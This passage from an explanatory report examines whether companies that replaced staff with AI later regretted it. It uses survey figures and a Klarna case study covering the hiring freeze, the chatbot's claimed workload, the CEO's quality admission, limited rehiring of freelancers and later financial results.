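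Its respondents were more positive about the technology. AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems at 21.4% of organisations and successfully replaced some of them at another 66.1%. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. Many of these employers apparently found that AI could do part of the work, but that they had cut too many people or the wrong ones.

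### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of an employer that replaced people with AI and regretted it. Careerminds wrote that Klarna's chief executive "started rehiring those roles", but the company gives a rather different account.

Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year because it didn't replace people who left, Finextra reported. Klarna said its customer service chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. AI was therefore a stated reason for employing fewer people, but this reduction didn't come from layoffs.

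In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, which resulted in "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. But a Klarna spokesperson said the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and was "very much still AI-first", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025).

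At that point Klarna had two of the new freelancers. EMARKETER reported that Klarna planned to use such workers to replace a few thousand agents it already employed through other companies. Most of the planned hiring would therefore not have restored the jobs that Klarna had left empty.

Siemiatkowski's admission is good evidence that AI alone was not giving customers the service Klarna wanted in 2025. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately, then quickly passed him to a human. It could evidently handle simple questions, which may be most of what customers ask.

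The strategy also seems to have helped Klarna financially, although its accounts don't show how much AI contributed. Klarna reported that between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, its revenue rose 104%, its operating expenses fell 8% and its headcount fell 49%. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue was up another 12% and its net loss was smaller than a year earlier. If Klarna started with the 5,500 employees that Careerminds mentions, it had about 2,800 at the end of 2025, more than six months after news outlets reported that it was hiring people again.
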